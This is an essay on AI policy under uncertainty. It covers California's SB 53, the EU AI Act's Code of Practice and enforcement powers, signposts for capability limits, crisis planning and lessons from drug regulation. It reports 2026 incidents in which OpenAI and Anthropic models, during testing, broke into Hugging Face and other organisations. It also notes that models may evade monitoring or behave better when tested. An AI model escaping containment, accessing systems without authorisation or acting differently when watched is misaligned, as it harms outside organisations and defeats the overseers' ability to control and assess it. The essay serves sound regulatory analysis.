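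Brookings, a think tank, describes California's approach as building the evidence for future regulation without freezing the technology. This aim is sensible and close to what both sides of the dispute over evidence-based policy wanted, but legislators weakened the bill in ways that reduce the evidence. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, they dropped independent audits and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which for loss of control over a model means death or injury. A developer whose model breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody may have nothing to report under that heading, although such near misses are some of the best evidence a state could get before a disaster.

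A framework can also satisfy these laws without including any probabilities. An official learns as little from "We consider the risk low" in a legal filing as from the same sentence in a press release.

### A duty to forecast

The EU asks developers for a forecast, though in a voluntary document. Its Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the first commitment in the safety and security chapter, each signatory must write a framework that defines tiers of risk based on what its models can do. It must also estimate when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached, and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and other companies' forecasts.

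The Code's question is better designed than a simple demand for a probability. The company knows its own plans, the answer will be known within a few years, and people who distrust single numbers can give ranges. A signatory would also find it hard to tell investors that it expects to cross a threshold while telling the regulator that nobody can predict such things.

The duty has two weaknesses. First, a company can answer "between 2027 and 2030" without saying how confident it is, so nobody can score the forecast later. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could fix this by asking for the dates by which the company sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of crossing the tier. Second, signatories send their full frameworks to the AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only if that helps to deal with the risk, so outsiders may never be able to check the forecasting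 record.

### Powers to intervene later

A regulator can also act once a model causes trouble, without settling p. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales and run its own evaluations, under procedures reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

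The developers' duties began a year before these powers did. According to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025), the Commission planned to cover the gap by relying on alerts from a panel of independent scientists. But the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* dates the members' appointment to 1 June 2026, so the panel was in place for only the last two months of that gap.

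By then AI agents were already getting out of their test environments. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

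Five months from disclosure to a formal investigation is slow compared with the pace of AI, though not for a regulator that has to establish the facts and survive an appeal. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, models can complete tasks about 2.6 times as long after five months. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can answer an order to restrict a model by saying that it has already shut the model down and now uses another.

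Fines don't depend on the old model still being in use. A company with yearly sales of $50 billion would risk up to $1.5 billion. If its managers see a 10% chance that careless testing will lead to the maximum fine, the expected loss is $150 million, so any precaution that removes this risk for less is worth buying. The state makes the developer estimate the danger instead of doing so itself, which is reasonable because the developer has better information. But this company's fine can't exceed $1.5 billion however many people its model harms, so the threat works much less well for catastrophes than for break-ins.

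### The research exemption

The companies may also be able to argue that the law doesn't apply. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, a model for internal use only had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach.

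The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Andrš also argues that models a company never releases may fall under the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product goes on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase fits a trial a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory much better than it fits an accidental escape.

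The Commission's reading fits the danger better, because Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not OpenAI ever meant to sell the model. If courts prefer the narrower reading, the EU's strongest powers would start only at release, and a company could keep its most dangerous model in-house without facing them. The planned investigations would at least force a decision between the two readings. Even the duty to report incidents is uncertain. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

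### Rules that change with the evidence

Lawmakers who expect to be wrong can decide in advance how a rule will change, most simply through a review clause. The AI Act lets the Commission move the 10^25 threshold without a new law, subject to objections from the European Parliament and member states. California legislators considered letting the attorney general adjust the scope of SB 53 but settled for a yearly report with recommendations, so any change needs another bill. The AI Act's general reviews come every four years. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year, it will be 1/81 of its original level by the next review, so the Commission's power to act sooner is important.

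An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators. The American terrorism insurance law had one, and as the date approached in 2007, it gave Congress a reason to look at RAND's analysis. But an expiry date also makes lapsing the default, so opponents of a safety rule only have to delay the renewal vote to end it.

Lawmakers can also agree on a signpost, an observation that will trigger a particular change. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one for AI companies in November 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that each company would adopt common limits based on measures such as pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before later training. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a stated milestone.

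Kaplan welcomed the idea but thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, because later training had improved them. A limit on loss would have treated the three models the same, and might have encouraged developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could bring other safety risks. Anthropic would combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new AI they do, which would cover more of the danger but leave more room for dispute.

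Lawmakers who use a signpost also need a rule for uncertain measurements. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was too imprecise to show whether the model had passed a time horizon of 24 hours. If a law required stronger safeguards past 24 hours, they would apply based on the upper end of METR's interval but not the lower end. Unless lawmakers decide in advance how to treat such a result, their disagreement about p will return when it comes in.

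Mengesha cites experiments that show why vague thresholds are dangerous. In games where players must jointly pay to avoid a catastrophe, contributions collapse when players don't know where the threshold is, even if they would all prefer to cooperate. This favours indicators that people can measure exactly, such as computing power, but computing power has been a poor guide to an AI system's ability.

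### Planning the response

A government can also prepare for an AI crisis without ranking crises by likelihood. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* criticises Britain's national risk assessment for leaving out new risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. Officials who must supply a figure may leave out the dangers they find hardest to estimate. A high ranking doesn't guarantee good preparation either. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate how people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

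The proposed method starts with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Planners write eight scenarios for each, one for every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. For each government capability, such as shutting down access to a model, they ask whether it would apply, whether officials could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects, and look for capabilities that do well under several decision rules.

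In a pilot rating of crisis-response capabilities, mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every ranking rule. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright, under which containing a deployed model ranked first. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities rated were indispensable, so lacking any one of them could defeat the whole response. The planners acknowledge that these results are preliminary. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

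They also gave the scenarios no weights, which in practice means counting them equally, and chose the more severe scenario when several fit. Judgements of likelihood therefore re-enter the analysis, as they do in robust decision making. This matters less for choosing a crisis contact than for deciding whether to ban a model, because coordination is useful in so many scenarios that few plausible weights would rank it much lower.

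Mengesha proposes a public registry to address what he calls the coordination gap. Companies' safety policies focus on preventing disasters and barely cover how companies, cloud providers and governments would respond to one together. A public authority would write disaster scenarios, and each organisation would file a response plan that included what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. Some might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. Organisations can tell each other whom they would call even if they disagree completely about the chance of a model escaping.

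The filings would probably be most useful where companies are least willing to write them. Mengesha acknowledges that committing to a precise trigger leaves a company less room to bargain with regulators and competitors. A bond also needs a neutral party to decide whether the trigger has occurred, and Anthropic's case shows how long people can argue about that.

### The comparison with medicines

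Medicines regulators have long acted without first proving danger. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of safety. The law then allowed the company to start selling the drug after 60 days unless she objected. She had no proof that thalidomide harmed unborn children, but she did not need it to object. By late 1961, when its makers began withdrawing it in other countries, the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress then changed the law so that a new drug stays off the market until the agency approves it.

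Companies can meet this burden without anyone stating a prior credence, because clinical trials produce an upper limit that a regulator can use. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, since at that rate the chance of seeing no cases would be only about 5% (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05).

A developer could run 3,000 test conversations without getting a dangerous answer, but the same calculation would be much less informative. Patients in a trial resemble later patients, whereas criminals look for the one conversation in a million that produces a dangerous answer. A model may also behave better because it is being tested, which a patient's liver does not do. Doctors prescribe a drug for particular illnesses, so a regulator can weigh its benefits and risks for the people who take it. A general-purpose model has countless uses, and its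 worst effects may fall on people who never use it. Drug trials also often take years. A drug doesn't change in that time, but an AI model would be obsolete before the trial ended.

Approval for sale would also come too late to prevent incidents like those of 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations while the companies were still testing them. An earlier step in drug regulation is a closer parallel. Before an American company gives a new drug to its first volunteer, it must send the regulator its laboratory and animal results and wait 30 days for any objection. An AI law could require something similar before a developer runs a powerful new model in a test environment with any route to the internet. The developer would have to show that the environment can contain the model. Engineers can check this without agreeing on what the model can do, although a more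 capable model may find a way out that they missed.
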